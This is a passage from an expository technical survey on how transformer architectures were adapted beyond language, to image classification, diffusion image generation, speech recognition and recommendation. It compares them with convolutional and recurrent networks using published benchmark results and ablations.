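The evidence suggests that pretraining on raw text contributed more to the generality of these models than the transformer did. The most direct comparison is in the GPT paper, where Radford and colleagues removed pretraining in one experiment and replaced the transformer with an LSTM in another. They averaged the scores over eight tasks:

| Version | Average of 8 tasks | MultiNLI | Sentence similarity |
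|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with pretraining | 74.7 | 81.8 | 82.0 |
| Transformer without pretraining | 59.9 | 75.7 | 30.9 |
| LSTM with pretraining | 69.1 | 73.7 | 71.8 |

Removing pretraining lowered the average score by 14.8 points, and replacing the transformer lowered it by 5.6. One task, judging how similar two sentences are, accounts for much of the first drop. Without that task, the drops are about 9.5 and 4.8 points, so pretraining still mattered about twice as much as the architecture. The architecture mattered more only on MultiNLI, which has several hundred thousand labelled examples and may therefore leave less for pretraining to add.

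The experiment has two weaknesses. The LSTM had one layer and the transformer had 12, so some of the 5.6 points may come from depth instead of attention. The experiment also didn't include an LSTM without pretraining, so the results don't show whether pretraining helps a transformer more than it helps an LSTM.

ELMo and ULMFiT show that recurrent networks benefit from pretraining too. On GLUE, the better of two LSTM systems that used ELMo scored 68.9, compared with GPT's 72.8. That gap overstates the effect of architecture because the systems also differed in training data and method. ELMo learned from sentences in shuffled order, so it could not learn connections between them, while GPT learned from whole books. ELMo also passed its vectors to a separate network for each task, whereas GPT adjusted the pretrained network itself.

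Danieli and colleagues have since shown, with 7-billion-parameter models, that recurrent networks trained on far more text come much closer to transformers. With the same objective and enough text, a recurrent network would probably also have become a general language model.

In 2018, however, training an LSTM on 300 billion tokens would have been extremely slow because it had to process them step by step. The transformer made training on that scale practical. It also made it easy to retrieve information from the input, which matters most when a model has to learn a task from examples in that input.

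## Why can the same layers read images?

A transformer can process both text and images because its layers need only a list of vectors. Researchers had applied self-attention to images since 2018, but most let each pixel attend only to its neighbourhood or added attention to a convolutional network. In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) changed the 2017 design as little as possible. Their Vision Transformer (ViT) is an ordinary transformer encoder, and almost everything specific to images happens before its first layer.

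### From pixels to a label

ViT usually cuts a 224 × 224 image into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 × 16 pixels. Every pixel has a value for red, green and blue, so a patch consists of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The model multiplies these by the same matrix of parameters, E, for every patch to get the patch's embedding, which also has 768 numbers in the base model.

The model then puts a class token at the front of the sequence, as BERT does. This is a vector that starts out the same for every image. Finally, the model adds a position vector to each of the 197 tokens:

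z₀ = [c; x₁E; x₂E; …; x₁₉₆E] + P

Here c is the class token, xᵢ holds the pixel values of patch i, and P is the table of position vectors. Training sets c, E and P along with the other parameters. P started with no information about rows and columns, but after training, neighbouring patches had similar position vectors. In a quick test on ImageNet, leaving out the position vectors lowered accuracy from 64.2% to 61.4%, while a two-dimensional scheme did no better than numbering the patches in order.

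The 197 vectors pass through 12 encoder blocks. In a trained model, some heads in the lowest layers attended to most of the image, while others attended mainly to nearby patches. After the last block, a small classifier takes the class token's vector and gives a probability to each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The classifier uses only this vector, so attention has to gather the relevant information into it.

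The base model has 86 million parameters, ViT-Large has 307 million in 24 blocks, and ViT-Huge has 632 million in 32 blocks. Larger images need no new layers. At 384 by 384 pixels, the same patch size gives 576 tokens, and the team only had to interpolate the position embeddings to cover them.

### How much data it needs

Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained their models on three labelled datasets of different sizes, then fine-tuned them on ImageNet:

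| Pretraining set | Images | ViT-Base | ViT-Large | ViT-Huge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 77.9% | 76.5% | – |
| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | 84.0% | 85.2% | 85.1% |
| JFT-300M, a private Google collection | 303 million | 84.2% | 87.1% | 88.0% |

When trained on ImageNet alone, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, and both did worse than ResNets, the convolutional networks with residual connections that were then the standard choice. When trained on JFT, the transformers beat the ResNets. When both were trained on random subsets of JFT, a ViT that ran slightly faster than a 50-layer ResNet did much worse than the ResNet with 9 million images, but better with 90 million or more. This fits the ConViT results, in which convolutional assumptions helped most when data was scarce.

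The transformers also needed less compute. ViT-Huge reached 88.55% at higher resolution after 2,500 core-days on Google's TPU chips, while a large ResNet pretrained on the same images had reached 87.54% after 9,900. The two had different training schedules and optimisers, so Dosovitskiy and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison of 18 models. On average, the ResNets needed two to four times as much compute to match the ViTs. For example, a ViT-Large reached 87.1% with 1.6 × 10²¹ operations, and a ResNet reached 87.2% with 3.3 × 10²¹.

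Hybrids, which ran a small ResNet first and fed its output to a transformer, did best when compute was limited. One scored 84.9% with about half the compute of a ViT-Base that scored 84.2%. The advantage disappeared at the largest size tested.

### Less data, better training

ViT's dependence on a private dataset came largely from how it was trained. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, trained a network identical to ViT-Base on ImageNet alone, using one machine for less than three days. At a resolution of 384 pixels, their version, DeiT, scored 83.1%, compared with 77.9% for the original.

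Much of the gain came from data augmentation, which alters the training images so that the network rarely processes the same one twice. DeiT's augmentation distorts images, erases parts of them, blends pairs of images and their labels, and pastes a piece of one image into another. At 224 pixels, DeiT scored 81.8%. Removing the blending and pasting lowered the score to 75.8%, and using an older optimiser instead lowered it to 74.5%.

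Touvron and colleagues then added distillation, in which a network learns from another network's answers as well as from the true labels. They gave DeiT an extra token, much like the class token, and trained it to predict the category chosen by the other network, called the teacher. Accuracy at 224 pixels rose to 83.4%. Unexpectedly, a convolutional teacher with 80.0% accuracy produced a better student (82.7%) than a transformer teacher with 81.8% accuracy did (81.9%). The researchers think the convolutional teacher probably passed on some of its assumptions about images. DeiT therefore doesn't need 300 million images, but part of its improvement came from a convolutional network.

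### Bringing back locality

Classification assigns one label to a whole image, but many tasks require predictions for specific parts of it. Object detection draws boxes around objects, and semantic segmentation assigns a category to every pixel. ViT's patches are coarse for these tasks, and smaller ones require much more computation. Patches 4 pixels wide would turn a 224×224-pixel image into 3,136 tokens, and each head would compute 9.8 million attention weights.

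Liu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Swin Transformer*, made small patches affordable by letting each token attend only to the 49 tokens in its own 7 × 7 window. If an image has N tokens and each vector has C numbers, the cost of an attention layer falls from

4NC² + 2N²C to 4NC² + 2 × 49 × NC

so it grows in proportion to the size of the image and not to its square. In the example, each head needs about 154,000 weights, or 64 times fewer. Fixed windows would isolate parts of the image from one another, so every second block shifts the windows by three patches, which puts tokens from either side of an old border into the same window. Between stages, the network merges each 2 × 2 group of tokens into one. Later layers therefore work with fewer tokens that each cover more of the image, as in most convolutional networks.

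| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Detection score | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Small | 79.8% | 48.0 | 44.0 |
| Swin-Tiny without shifting | 80.2% | 47.7 | 43.3 |
| Swin-Tiny | 81.3% | 50.5 | 46.1 |

On a scale of 0 to 100, the detection score measures how well predicted boxes match the true ones, and the segmentation score measures how well predicted regions overlap the true ones. Without shifting, Swin did slightly worse than DeiT on detection and segmentation, the two tasks Swin was designed for, so it needs the links between windows to outperform DeiT.

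Liu, Lin and colleagues also tried a sliding window, which centres each token's neighbourhood on that token, as a convolution does. It was just as accurate (81.4%) but processed only 488 images a second, compared with 755 for the shifted window. Tokens in a shifted window share the same keys, so a chip can fetch them together. Hardware efficiency again decided the choice of design.

### A modernised convolutional network

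Swin had reintroduced two features of convolutional networks, locality and a shrinking grid. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, tried the reverse. They gave a convolutional network the other features of a transformer, one at a time, and never added attention. All the versions trained on ImageNet alone:

| Change, added to those above it | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with its usual training | 76.1% |
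| Training recipe close to that of DeiT and Swin | 78.8% |
| Blocks redistributed among stages, image cut into 4-pixel patches | 79.5% |
| Filters that each handle one channel, longer vectors | 80.5% |
| Transformer-like expansion inside the block, 7 × 7 filters | 80.6% |
| Fewer activation functions and normalisation layers, layer normalisation | 81.5% |
| Separate layers for shrinking the grid | 82.0% |

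Swin-Tiny scored 81.3% with about the same compute. The new training recipe accounted for 2.7 of the 5.9 points gained, so part of the advantage transformers showed over conventionally trained ResNets in earlier comparisons came from training, not architecture.

The finished network, ConvNeXt, also performed well with more data. After pretraining on 14 million images, its large version scored 87.5% to Swin's 87.3%, and a still larger ConvNeXt reached 87.8%. A version without the shrinking grid matched ViT at three sizes, and both scored 82.6% with about 305 million parameters. However, the largest ViTs were trained on far more than 14 million images, and many researchers still expected transformers to pull ahead with billions.

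### Convolutional networks at the scale of billions of images

Smith, Brock and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested that expectation in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023). They used NFNet, a ResNet-like design from 2021 without normalisation layers, and left its architecture unchanged. They pretrained networks of several depths and widths on JFT-4B, which has about 4 billion labelled images in 30,000 categories. Training runs lasted from a quarter of a pass through the data to eight passes and used 400 to 110,000 TPU-v4 core hours.

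On held-out images, the loss fell along a straight line when plotted against compute with both axes logarithmic, the same kind of scaling law found for language models. The best model size and the best number of passes both grew with the compute budget, and a reliable rule was to increase them at the same rate. The learning rate was also easy to tune. The best value was about 1.6 for short runs and fell slowly as models and runs grew.

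The team then fine-tuned the networks on ImageNet for 50 passes. The largest scored 90.3%, or 90.4% when training included several altered copies of each image. The best result for an NFNet without extra data was 86.8%, so convolutional networks also gain a great deal from large-scale pretraining. Smith and colleagues compared these results with published ViTs, which had trained on a 3-billion-image version of JFT, and estimated how long those models would take on the same chips:

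| Model | Design | TPU-v4 core hours | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3–90.4% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer, optimised shape | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

Smith and colleagues found no strong evidence that pretrained ViTs outperform pretrained convolutional networks in a fair comparison. In their view, compute and data matter most for any sensibly designed model. This undercuts the main support for the claim that attention scales better in vision, because ViTs' two- to fourfold advantage in 2020 was over ResNets and disappears against a stronger convolutional network.

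The result does not prove that the two designs scale identically. NFNets suit TPU-v4 chips particularly well. On the older TPU-v3, the largest NFNet would apparently need about 250,000 core hours (the paper prints "250", almost certainly an error), compared with 210,000 for ViT-g/14. The study also relied on ViT results from other teams and on a single test, ImageNet, where scores were already close to the ceiling. ViT-G/14 used more than twice the compute of ViT-g/14 and gained only a quarter of a point, so the test could hardly have revealed a difference in scaling at that level.

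Convolutional networks already process every part of an image at once, so the transformer lacked the advantage it had over recurrent networks. This may be why its lead in vision was smaller and easier to close.

### Replacing attention with something simpler

If convolution can do the work of attention in images, perhaps the rest of the block matters more. Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021), in *MLP-Mixer*, removed both operations. Their network arranges the image as a table with a row for each patch and a column for each channel. One small feed-forward network processes each column, which mixes information between patches, and another processes each row, as in a transformer:

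U = X + W₂σ(W₁X), column by column, and Y = U + W₄σ(W₃U), row by row

X is the table, each W is a table of parameters, and σ is a nonlinear function. The formulas leave out normalisation. How much one patch affects another depends on fixed parameters, whereas in attention it depends on how well their contents match. The network needs no positional encoding because each patch has its own parameters in W₁.

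After pretraining on JFT-300M, the largest Mixer scored 87.9% on ImageNet and ran 2.5 times faster than ViT-Huge, which scored 88.6%. The gap between comparable models was 1.2 points after pretraining on 14 million images and about 3 points after training on ImageNet alone. Both networks reached a similar training loss on ImageNet, so Mixer did worse there because it generalised less well from little data.

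In *MetaFormer Is Actually What You Need for Vision*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2021) replaced attention with an average. In their PoolFormer, each token receives the mean of the 3 × 3 block of tokens around it, minus its own vector, and this step has no parameters. They kept the feed-forward layers, residual connections and normalisation. Trained on ImageNet alone, a PoolFormer with 56 million parameters scored 82.1%, while DeiT-Base scored 81.8% with 86 million parameters and twice the compute. Yu and colleagues concluded that the general structure, which they named MetaFormer, contributes more to performance than the particular way of mixing tokens.

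That comparison favours PoolFormer, because it has a shrinking grid and DeiT does not. Swin-Small, which has both attention and a shrinking grid, scored 83.0%, against 82.1% for the PoolFormer model that uses about the same compute. Attention therefore added about a percentage point in this setting, a real but small gain compared with what the rest of the network achieved with plain averaging.

Language models with fixed attention weights lost much more than image models did, and they nearly failed at looking things up. Recognising an object may depend less on finding one particular item elsewhere in the input. Better ways of mixing tokens still help image models somewhat. *Unifying Convolution and Attention via Convolutional Nearest Neighbors* (2025) describes a ViT-Base in which each token draws on only 25 others. It scored 81.6%, compared with 80.9% for ordinary attention trained the same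 way.

### Generating images and video

Transformers also generate images, mostly as diffusion models. During training, a diffusion model receives an image with random noise added and learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps. Until 2022, the network that predicted the noise was usually a U-Net, a largely convolutional design that shrinks the image and then enlarges it again.

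In *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022), William Peebles and Saining Xie replaced the U-Net used in diffusion models with a transformer. A separate network first compresses a 256 × 256-pixel image into a 32 × 32 grid with four numbers at each position. Cutting this grid into 2 × 2 patches gives 256 tokens. The blocks are close to ViT's, but a small network uses the current noise level and the requested category to compute how each normalisation layer should scale and shift the tokens. After the last block, a linear layer predicts the noise in each token's patch.

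Peebles and Xie trained 12 such models, combining four network sizes with three patch sizes. They measured quality with FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower scores are better. FID fell steadily as compute per step rose, with a correlation of −0.93. Smaller patches improved the images while adding almost no parameters, so compute predicted quality better than model size did. The best model reached an FID of 2.27 on ImageNet, compared with 3.60 for the previous best diffusion model. But most of this evidence compares transformers with one another, so it shows that they improve with scale, not that U-Nets would have stopped improving.

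The same method works for video if each patch covers a short span of time as well as a small area. OpenAI's video generator Sora, announced in 2024, works this way. OpenAI published sample videos that were clearly better with more training compute, though it gave no measurements.

### Pretraining without labels

Language models learn from raw text, while most of the image models above needed labels. Dosovitskiy and colleagues adapted BERT's training to images by hiding half the patches and training the network to predict their average colours. This raised ViT-Base's accuracy from 77.9% to 79.9%, still 4 points behind pretraining with labels.

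Later methods closed this gap. *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding* (2026) lists several that trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, such as masked autoencoders, which reconstruct hidden parts of an image. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method from Meta, used to train a ViT with 6.7 billion parameters on 1.7 billion images. The researchers selected these from about 17 billion public Instagram images, mainly to cover many kinds of content evenly.

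The method uses two networks, a student and a teacher whose parameters are a running average of the student's. They receive different crops of the same image, and the student learns to match the teacher's summary of the whole image. The student also learns to predict the teacher's vectors for patches hidden from the student.

Scaling this up caused a problem. Classification kept improving during training, but segmentation got worse after about 200,000 steps, because the vectors of individual patches became less specific to their location. Siméoni and colleagues added a penalty they call Gram anchoring:

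‖XₛXₛᵀ − XɢXɢᵀ‖²

Xₛ holds the student's patch vectors, scaled to length 1, and Xɢ those of an earlier version of the teacher. Each entry in a product XXᵀ is the similarity between two patches. The penalty therefore preserves the pattern of similarities from early in training while leaving the vectors free to change. It repaired the damage within about 10,000 steps, even when it was added only after a million steps. DINOv3 set records in detection (66.1) and segmentation (63.0) by training only new output parts on top of the frozen main network.

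More parameters help only when there are enough training images. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) trained models on ImageNet alone, using the predecessor of DINOv3's method. A much larger ViT was no better than ViT-Large at matching corresponding parts of objects (47.2% against 47.3%), even after three times as many training steps.

### Transformers, convolutions and hybrids in 2025 and 2026

Meta used DINOv3's large transformer as a teacher for smaller networks, both ViTs and ConvNeXts, which allows a comparison between the two designs at nearly equal compute:

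| DINOv3 student | ViT-S+ | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 29 million | 89 million |
| Operations per 512-pixel image | 79 billion | 81 billion |
| Accuracy on ObjectNet, photographs of objects in unusual settings | 54.6% | 61.3% |
| Segmentation score | 48.8 | 46.3 |

The ConvNeXt was better at recognising objects, while the ViT, with a third of the parameters, was better at segmentation. The teacher was a transformer, so the results don't show what a ConvNeXt could learn from the same images directly. Siméoni and colleagues recommend the ConvNeXts for devices with limited computing power. *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark for ultrasound images, includes both kinds of model among its baselines.

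Pretraining often makes more difference than the choice between a transformer and a convolutional network. The largest ConvNeXt scored 33.3 in segmentation after pretraining with labels on 14 million images and 47.8 when distilled from a DINOv3 model. *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2026) found a similar pattern in outdoor scenes. A 3-billion-parameter Swin pretrained with labels scored 66.1%, a DINOv3 ViT with 840 million parameters scored 74.7%, and two ConvNeXts with different pretraining scored 68.6% and 70.4%. The two transformers differ in both architecture and pretraining, but scores for the same ViT-Large still varied by 4.7 points when only its pretraining changed.

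Convolutional networks remain strong when data is limited. In *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), a convolutional network beat a ViT of almost the same size by 11 points at detecting objects in one set of aerial images, and the gap narrowed on a larger set. Among small networks, *UniConvNet* (2025) lists ImageNet accuracy of 81.3% for Swin-Tiny, 82.1% for ConvNeXt-Tiny and 83.5% for InternImage-T, a more recent convolutional design of similar size.

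Hybrids of convolution and attention also remain competitive. CoAtNet-1 scores 83.3% in the same list, though it has 42 million parameters to InternImage-T's 30 million. CAFormer, which *DualFormer* (2026) presents as a representative MetaFormer, uses convolution in its early stages, where the grid is fine and local detail matters. It uses self-attention in the later stages, where there are few enough tokens to compare them all.

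## What did speech recognition keep from the transformer, and what did it change?

Speech recognition converts a recording into text, so it resembles translation. The encoder takes in sound instead of a source sentence, and the decoder writes the transcript. Speech researchers adopted self-attention, but most also kept some convolution in the network.

### From sound to tokens

A digital recording is a list of air pressure measurements, often 16,000 a second. If each measurement became a token, 30 seconds of speech would fill 480,000 tokens. Most systems therefore cut the recording into overlapping frames, with a new 25-millisecond frame starting every 10 milliseconds. For each frame they compute the energy in about 80 frequency bands, spaced to match human hearing. The resulting table is called a spectrogram.

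Thirty seconds of speech gives 3,000 frames, and attention between all of them takes 9 million weights per head. Designers reduce this number by subsampling, which merges neighbouring frames. *Self-Attentional Acoustic Models* (2018) points out that merging every *a* frames into one divides the memory for the attention weights by *a*². Merging every four frames reduces the same recording to 750 tokens, which need about 560,000 weights per head.

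Convolutional layers usually do the merging by moving their filter two frames at a time. They also capture local detail, which matters in speech because a difference of a few hundredths of a second can separate "bat" from "pat". Positional encoding was also difficult, and *Self-Attentional Acoustic Models* found that adding position vectors to the input worked badly for sound. A network can learn word embeddings that keep content and position apart, but spectrogram values are fixed measurements. *Transformers with convolutional context for ASR* (2019) replaced the sine-and-cosine positions with early convolutional layers.

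### Speech-Transformer

In 2018 Linhao Dong, Shuang Xu and Bo Xu published Speech-Transformer, an early adaptation of the 2017 transformer to speech recognition. According to the online summary *Speech Transformer*, two convolutional layers shorten the spectrogram to a quarter of its length, and a nearly standard transformer then outputs the transcript one character at a time.

The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, omits or adds, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Speech-Transformer's error rate was 10.92% on newspaper sentences read aloud, after 1.2 days of training on one GPU. Most published systems had similar error rates but needed far more training.

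Karita, Chen and colleagues (2019) compared transformers with recurrent networks on 15 speech datasets in *A Comparative Study on Transformer vs RNN in Speech Applications*. The transformers made fewer errors on 13 of them, even though the team had tuned every stage except training for its recurrent systems. On LibriSpeech, a collection of almost 1,000 hours of transcribed audiobooks, the transformer reached the recurrent network's best accuracy about eight times faster. This fits Droppo and Elibol's finding that speech transformers gained more than speech LSTMs from extra compute. The transformer's main weakness was in producing transcripts, because attention takes a lot of computation on long recordings.

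### Transcribing live

Live captions need words within a second or so, but a standard transformer can't start until the recording ends. Its encoder attends to later sounds as well as earlier ones, and its decoder attends to the whole encoder output. Two older methods produce text without that decoder:

- Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) predicts one symbol, or a blank, for every audio token, then merges repeats and deletes blanks. Both "CC-A-TT" and "-C-A-T-" become "CAT". A chip can compute all the predictions at once, but each one ignores the others. Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, note that CTC models therefore often need a separate language model to correct them.
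- A transducer adds a network that processes the text written so far, and combines its output with each new audio token. It can write while the sound arrives.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Transducer*, replaced the LSTMs in a transducer with transformer layers, 18 for audio and two for text. Their model trained in about a day, compared with 3.5 days for an LSTM version of similar size. They also used masks to limit how many tokens each audio layer could attend to. Each token covers a 30-millisecond step, and the time spent waiting for future tokens adds up across the layers, so attending to two future tokens per layer delays the text by 18 × 2 × 30 milliseconds, or about 1.1 seconds.

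| Audio tokens available in each layer | Delay | Errors on clean LibriSpeech recordings | Errors on harder recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 past, 512 future | Until the recording ends | 2.4% | 5.6% |
| 512 past, 6 future | 3.2 seconds | 2.8% | 6.9% |
| 512 past, 2 future | 1.1 seconds | 3.0% | 7.7% |
| 10 past, 0 future | None | 4.2% | 11.3% |

The last model does a fixed amount of computation per token, as a recurrent network does, but it made twice as many errors on the harder recordings as the model with full attention. Live transcription is possible with attention, but it is considerably less accurate.

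### The Conformer

Gulati, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Conformer*, kept self-attention for links across the recording and added a convolution to every encoder block for local patterns. A block turns its input x into its output y in four steps:

x₁ = x + ½ FFN(x)

x₂ = x₁ + Attention(x₁)

x₃ = x₂ + Conv(x₂)

y = LayerNorm(x₃ + ½ FFN(x₃))

The Conformer replaces the transformer's feed-forward layer with two, one at each end of the block, and each contributes half of its output. The attention layer encodes relative positions. The convolution module first applies a learned gate that controls how much of each number passes through, then a filter 32 tokens wide that combines neighbouring tokens separately for each component of their vectors. The feed-forward layers, attention layer and convolution module each have a residual connection. The Conformer changes only the encoder, which Gulati and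 colleagues paired with a single-layer LSTM decoder.

The largest Conformer, with 119 million parameters, had error rates of 2.1% on the clean LibriSpeech test and 4.3% on the harder one. Zhang and colleagues' transformer, with 139 million parameters, had 2.4% and 5.6%. A Conformer with only 31 million parameters also did better than that transformer, at 2.3% and 5.0%. ContextNet, a convolutional network that uses a simple average to take in the wider recording, came close to the largest Conformer, with 2.1% and 4.6%.

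To find out where the improvement came from, Gulati and colleagues turned the Conformer back into an ordinary transformer block one step at a time, while keeping the number of parameters the same:

| Change, added to those above it | Errors, clean | Errors, harder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Older activation function | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| No convolution module | 2.1% | 4.9% |
| One feed-forward layer instead of two halves | 2.1% | 5.0% |
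| No relative positions | 2.4% | 5.6% |

Removing the convolution raised the error rate on harder recordings by 0.4 points and made almost no difference on clean ones. Gulati and colleagues call the convolution the most important of these features, but removing relative positions raised the error rate more, by 0.6 points. The order of the steps probably matters, because by the time they removed relative positions, the network had already lost its convolutions, which also carry information about which tokens are close together. The table therefore can't show how much relative positions contribute to a complete Conformer.

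The filter's exact width made little difference. Widths from 3 to 65 tokens gave error rates between 4.29% and 4.46% on the harder test, and a width of 32 gave the lowest.

Conformers also did well outside LibriSpeech. *Recent Developments on ESPnet Toolkit Boosted by Conformer* (2020) tested them on 25 speech collections in several languages. On AISHELL-1, a Mandarin collection, the Conformer got 4.7% of characters wrong and a transformer got 6.7%. The transformer had trained with less data augmentation, which accounts for some of the gap.

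Some layers of a speech transformer may not need attention across the whole recording. *On the Usefulness of Self-Attention for Automatic Speech Recognition with Transformers* (2020) replaced attention with feed-forward layers in the upper layers of the encoder and found that accuracy improved slightly on two English speech datasets. In ordinary speech transformers, attention in these upper layers was already concentrated on nearby tokens.

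### Pretraining on sound alone

Transcribed speech is expensive, and most of the world's nearly 7,000 languages have very little of it. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), a system from Facebook, learns from untranscribed recordings first. It takes the raw audio waveform as input instead of a spectrogram. Seven convolutional layers turn the waveform into one vector for every 20 milliseconds, and a transformer processes these vectors. Another convolution, 128 vectors wide, supplies their relative positions.

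Pretraining hides about half of the vectors, in stretches that average 0.3 seconds. At each hidden position, the network learns to pick out the right vector from among 100 wrong ones taken from the same recording. The loss is

−log [exp(s(c, q)/0.1) / Σ exp(s(c, q′)/0.1)]

where c is the transformer's output at that position, q is the right vector, the sum runs over all 101 candidates q′, and s measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The candidates are rounded to a limited set of codes. With exact vectors the network found the right candidate more often (78% of the time instead of 62%), but it was worse at speech recognition afterwards, because exact vectors also carry details of the speaker and background noise.

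Baevski and colleagues pretrained on 53,200 hours of audiobooks, then fine-tuned on transcribed speech from LibriSpeech:

| Transcribed speech used | Errors, clean | Errors, harder |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 4.8% | 8.2% |
| 1 hour | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| 100 hours | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 960 hours | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| 960 hours, no pretraining | 2.1% | 4.6% |

The ten-minute result depended heavily on a separate language model trained on text. Without it, the error rates were 40.2% and 38.7%. With all the transcribed speech, though, a plain transformer did worse than the Conformer without pretraining and better with it. The Conformer scored 1.9% and 3.9% with its own language model.

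### Learning from transcripts on the web

OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of web audio with existing transcripts, many of them imperfect. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) chose a standard encoder–decoder transformer so that improvements would reflect the data and not a new design. Two convolutional layers halve the number of frames, and the blocks after them contain no convolution. The largest version has 1.55 billion parameters. Special tokens at the start of the decoder's text set the language and choose between transcription and translation into English, so one network handles both tasks.

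Whisper and a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned on LibriSpeech both had a word error rate of 2.7% on clean LibriSpeech recordings. On 13 other English tests, Whisper averaged 12.8% and wav2vec 2.0 29.3%. Whisper was not trained specifically on any of these datasets, which suggests that its varied training data made it more reliable on unfamiliar recordings. The comparison may favour Whisper a little, because Radford and colleagues inspected its output while developing the rules for ignoring differences in spelling and punctuation.

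They also trained a medium-sized Whisper on parts of the data:

| Hours of training audio | Errors in English | Errors across many languages |
|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% | 92.4% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% | 56.6% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% | 36.4% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% | 29.2% |

The last 12.5-fold increase in training data lowered the English error rate by only one point. Radford and colleagues could not tell whether the models needed longer training and more parameters or were approaching the limit of what more data could improve, since the best English results were already close to those of professional transcribers.

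Whisper processes 30 seconds of audio at a time and uses the timestamps it predicts to move through longer recordings. Such short windows are common because attention over long inputs takes a lot of computation, but *How Much Context Does My Attention-Based ASR System Need?* (2023) found that accuracy on long recordings improved when models were trained with up to 21.8 minutes of context.

### Accuracy and speed in 2026

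*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is a public comparison of speech recognition systems. On 27 March 2026 it listed 86 systems, 74 of them open-source. Of the open-source systems, 28 used encoders based on the Conformer, 25 used Whisper's encoder and 15 used encoders pretrained without transcripts, such as wav2vec 2.0. A few of the leading and better-known models show how the designs differ. Speed is the number of seconds of audio a model transcribes per second, measured on the same GPU for every model.

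| Model | Encoder | Decoder | Average errors, short English recordings | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Labs Transcribe | Conformer type | Transformer | 5.42% | 525 |
| IBM Granite Speech 4.0 1B | Conformer | Language model | 5.52% | 280 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | Conformer type | Transducer | 6.05% | 3,390 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet CTC 1.1B | Conformer type | CTC | 7.40% | 2,730 |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | Whisper | Transformer | 7.44% | 146 |
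| NVIDIA FastConformer CTC Large | Conformer type | CTC | 8.96% | 6,400 |

Systems that paired a Conformer encoder with a transformer decoder were the most accurate. Six of the top ten systems used a large language model as the decoder. A large language model has the same basic architecture as a standard transformer decoder but has already been trained on a great deal of text, which helps it choose between words that sound alike. It also generates one token at a time and adds many parameters, so these systems are slow. CTC and transducer models were several times faster but somewhat less accurate. The best transducer ranked tenth and the best CTC model ranked 34th.

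Whisper-based models remained popular because they cover up to 99 languages. Encoders pretrained without transcripts covered more than 1,600, but the best of them ranked only 53rd in English. Commercial systems led on long recordings, where the best had an error rate of 7.32%, compared with 9.73% for the best open model. The leaderboard compares whole systems with different training data, so it can't isolate the effect of the encoder.

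IBM's Granite 5.0 TurboCTC, released in September 2026, is a compact Conformer. *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (Kingsbury, Saon and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder with 16 Conformer blocks, 470 million parameters and a CTC output. The encoder merges pairs of frames, and convolutions in its first two blocks halve the sequence twice more, leaving 12.5 tokens a second. Attention runs only within chunks of 128 tokens, about 10 seconds of sound in most layers, which limits computation as Swin's windows do for images.

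Two additions make up for some of what CTC lacks. The eighth block's predictions feed into the ninth, which lowered the average error rate from 6.00% to 5.83%. The team also trained the encoder to help a small temporary decoder match the predictions of an 8-billion-parameter language model, then discarded the decoder. This lowered the error rate to 5.75%, and further training on distorted speech lowered it to 5.72%. On 4 September 2026, the model was the fastest on the leaderboard, twice as fast as its nearest competitor. A version trained on more data was 0.7% behind the most accurate model.

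Self-attention has become standard in speech recognition, but Conformers, Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 all use convolution too. Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 use convolution mainly to prepare audio for an ordinary transformer, while Conformers use it in every block. Whisper's success suggests that enough data can largely make up for having no convolution inside the blocks. Conformers have still stayed ahead on accuracy and speed, and TurboCTC trained on only about 60,000 hours of audio, less than a tenth of Whisper's total.

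## How did the transformer come to recommendation systems?

A recommendation system picks a few items for one person from a catalogue that may contain hundreds of millions of videos, products or posts. It does this by estimating what the person will choose next, given what they chose before. Their history is already a sequence, so each past action can serve as a token, and a decoder can predict the next item much as GPT predicts the next word. But a film enters the network as a catalogue number, which has no content of its own, unlike a sound or an image patch. The network therefore has to learn an embedding for that number from the histories of the people who watched the film.

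### Embedding tables and feature crosses

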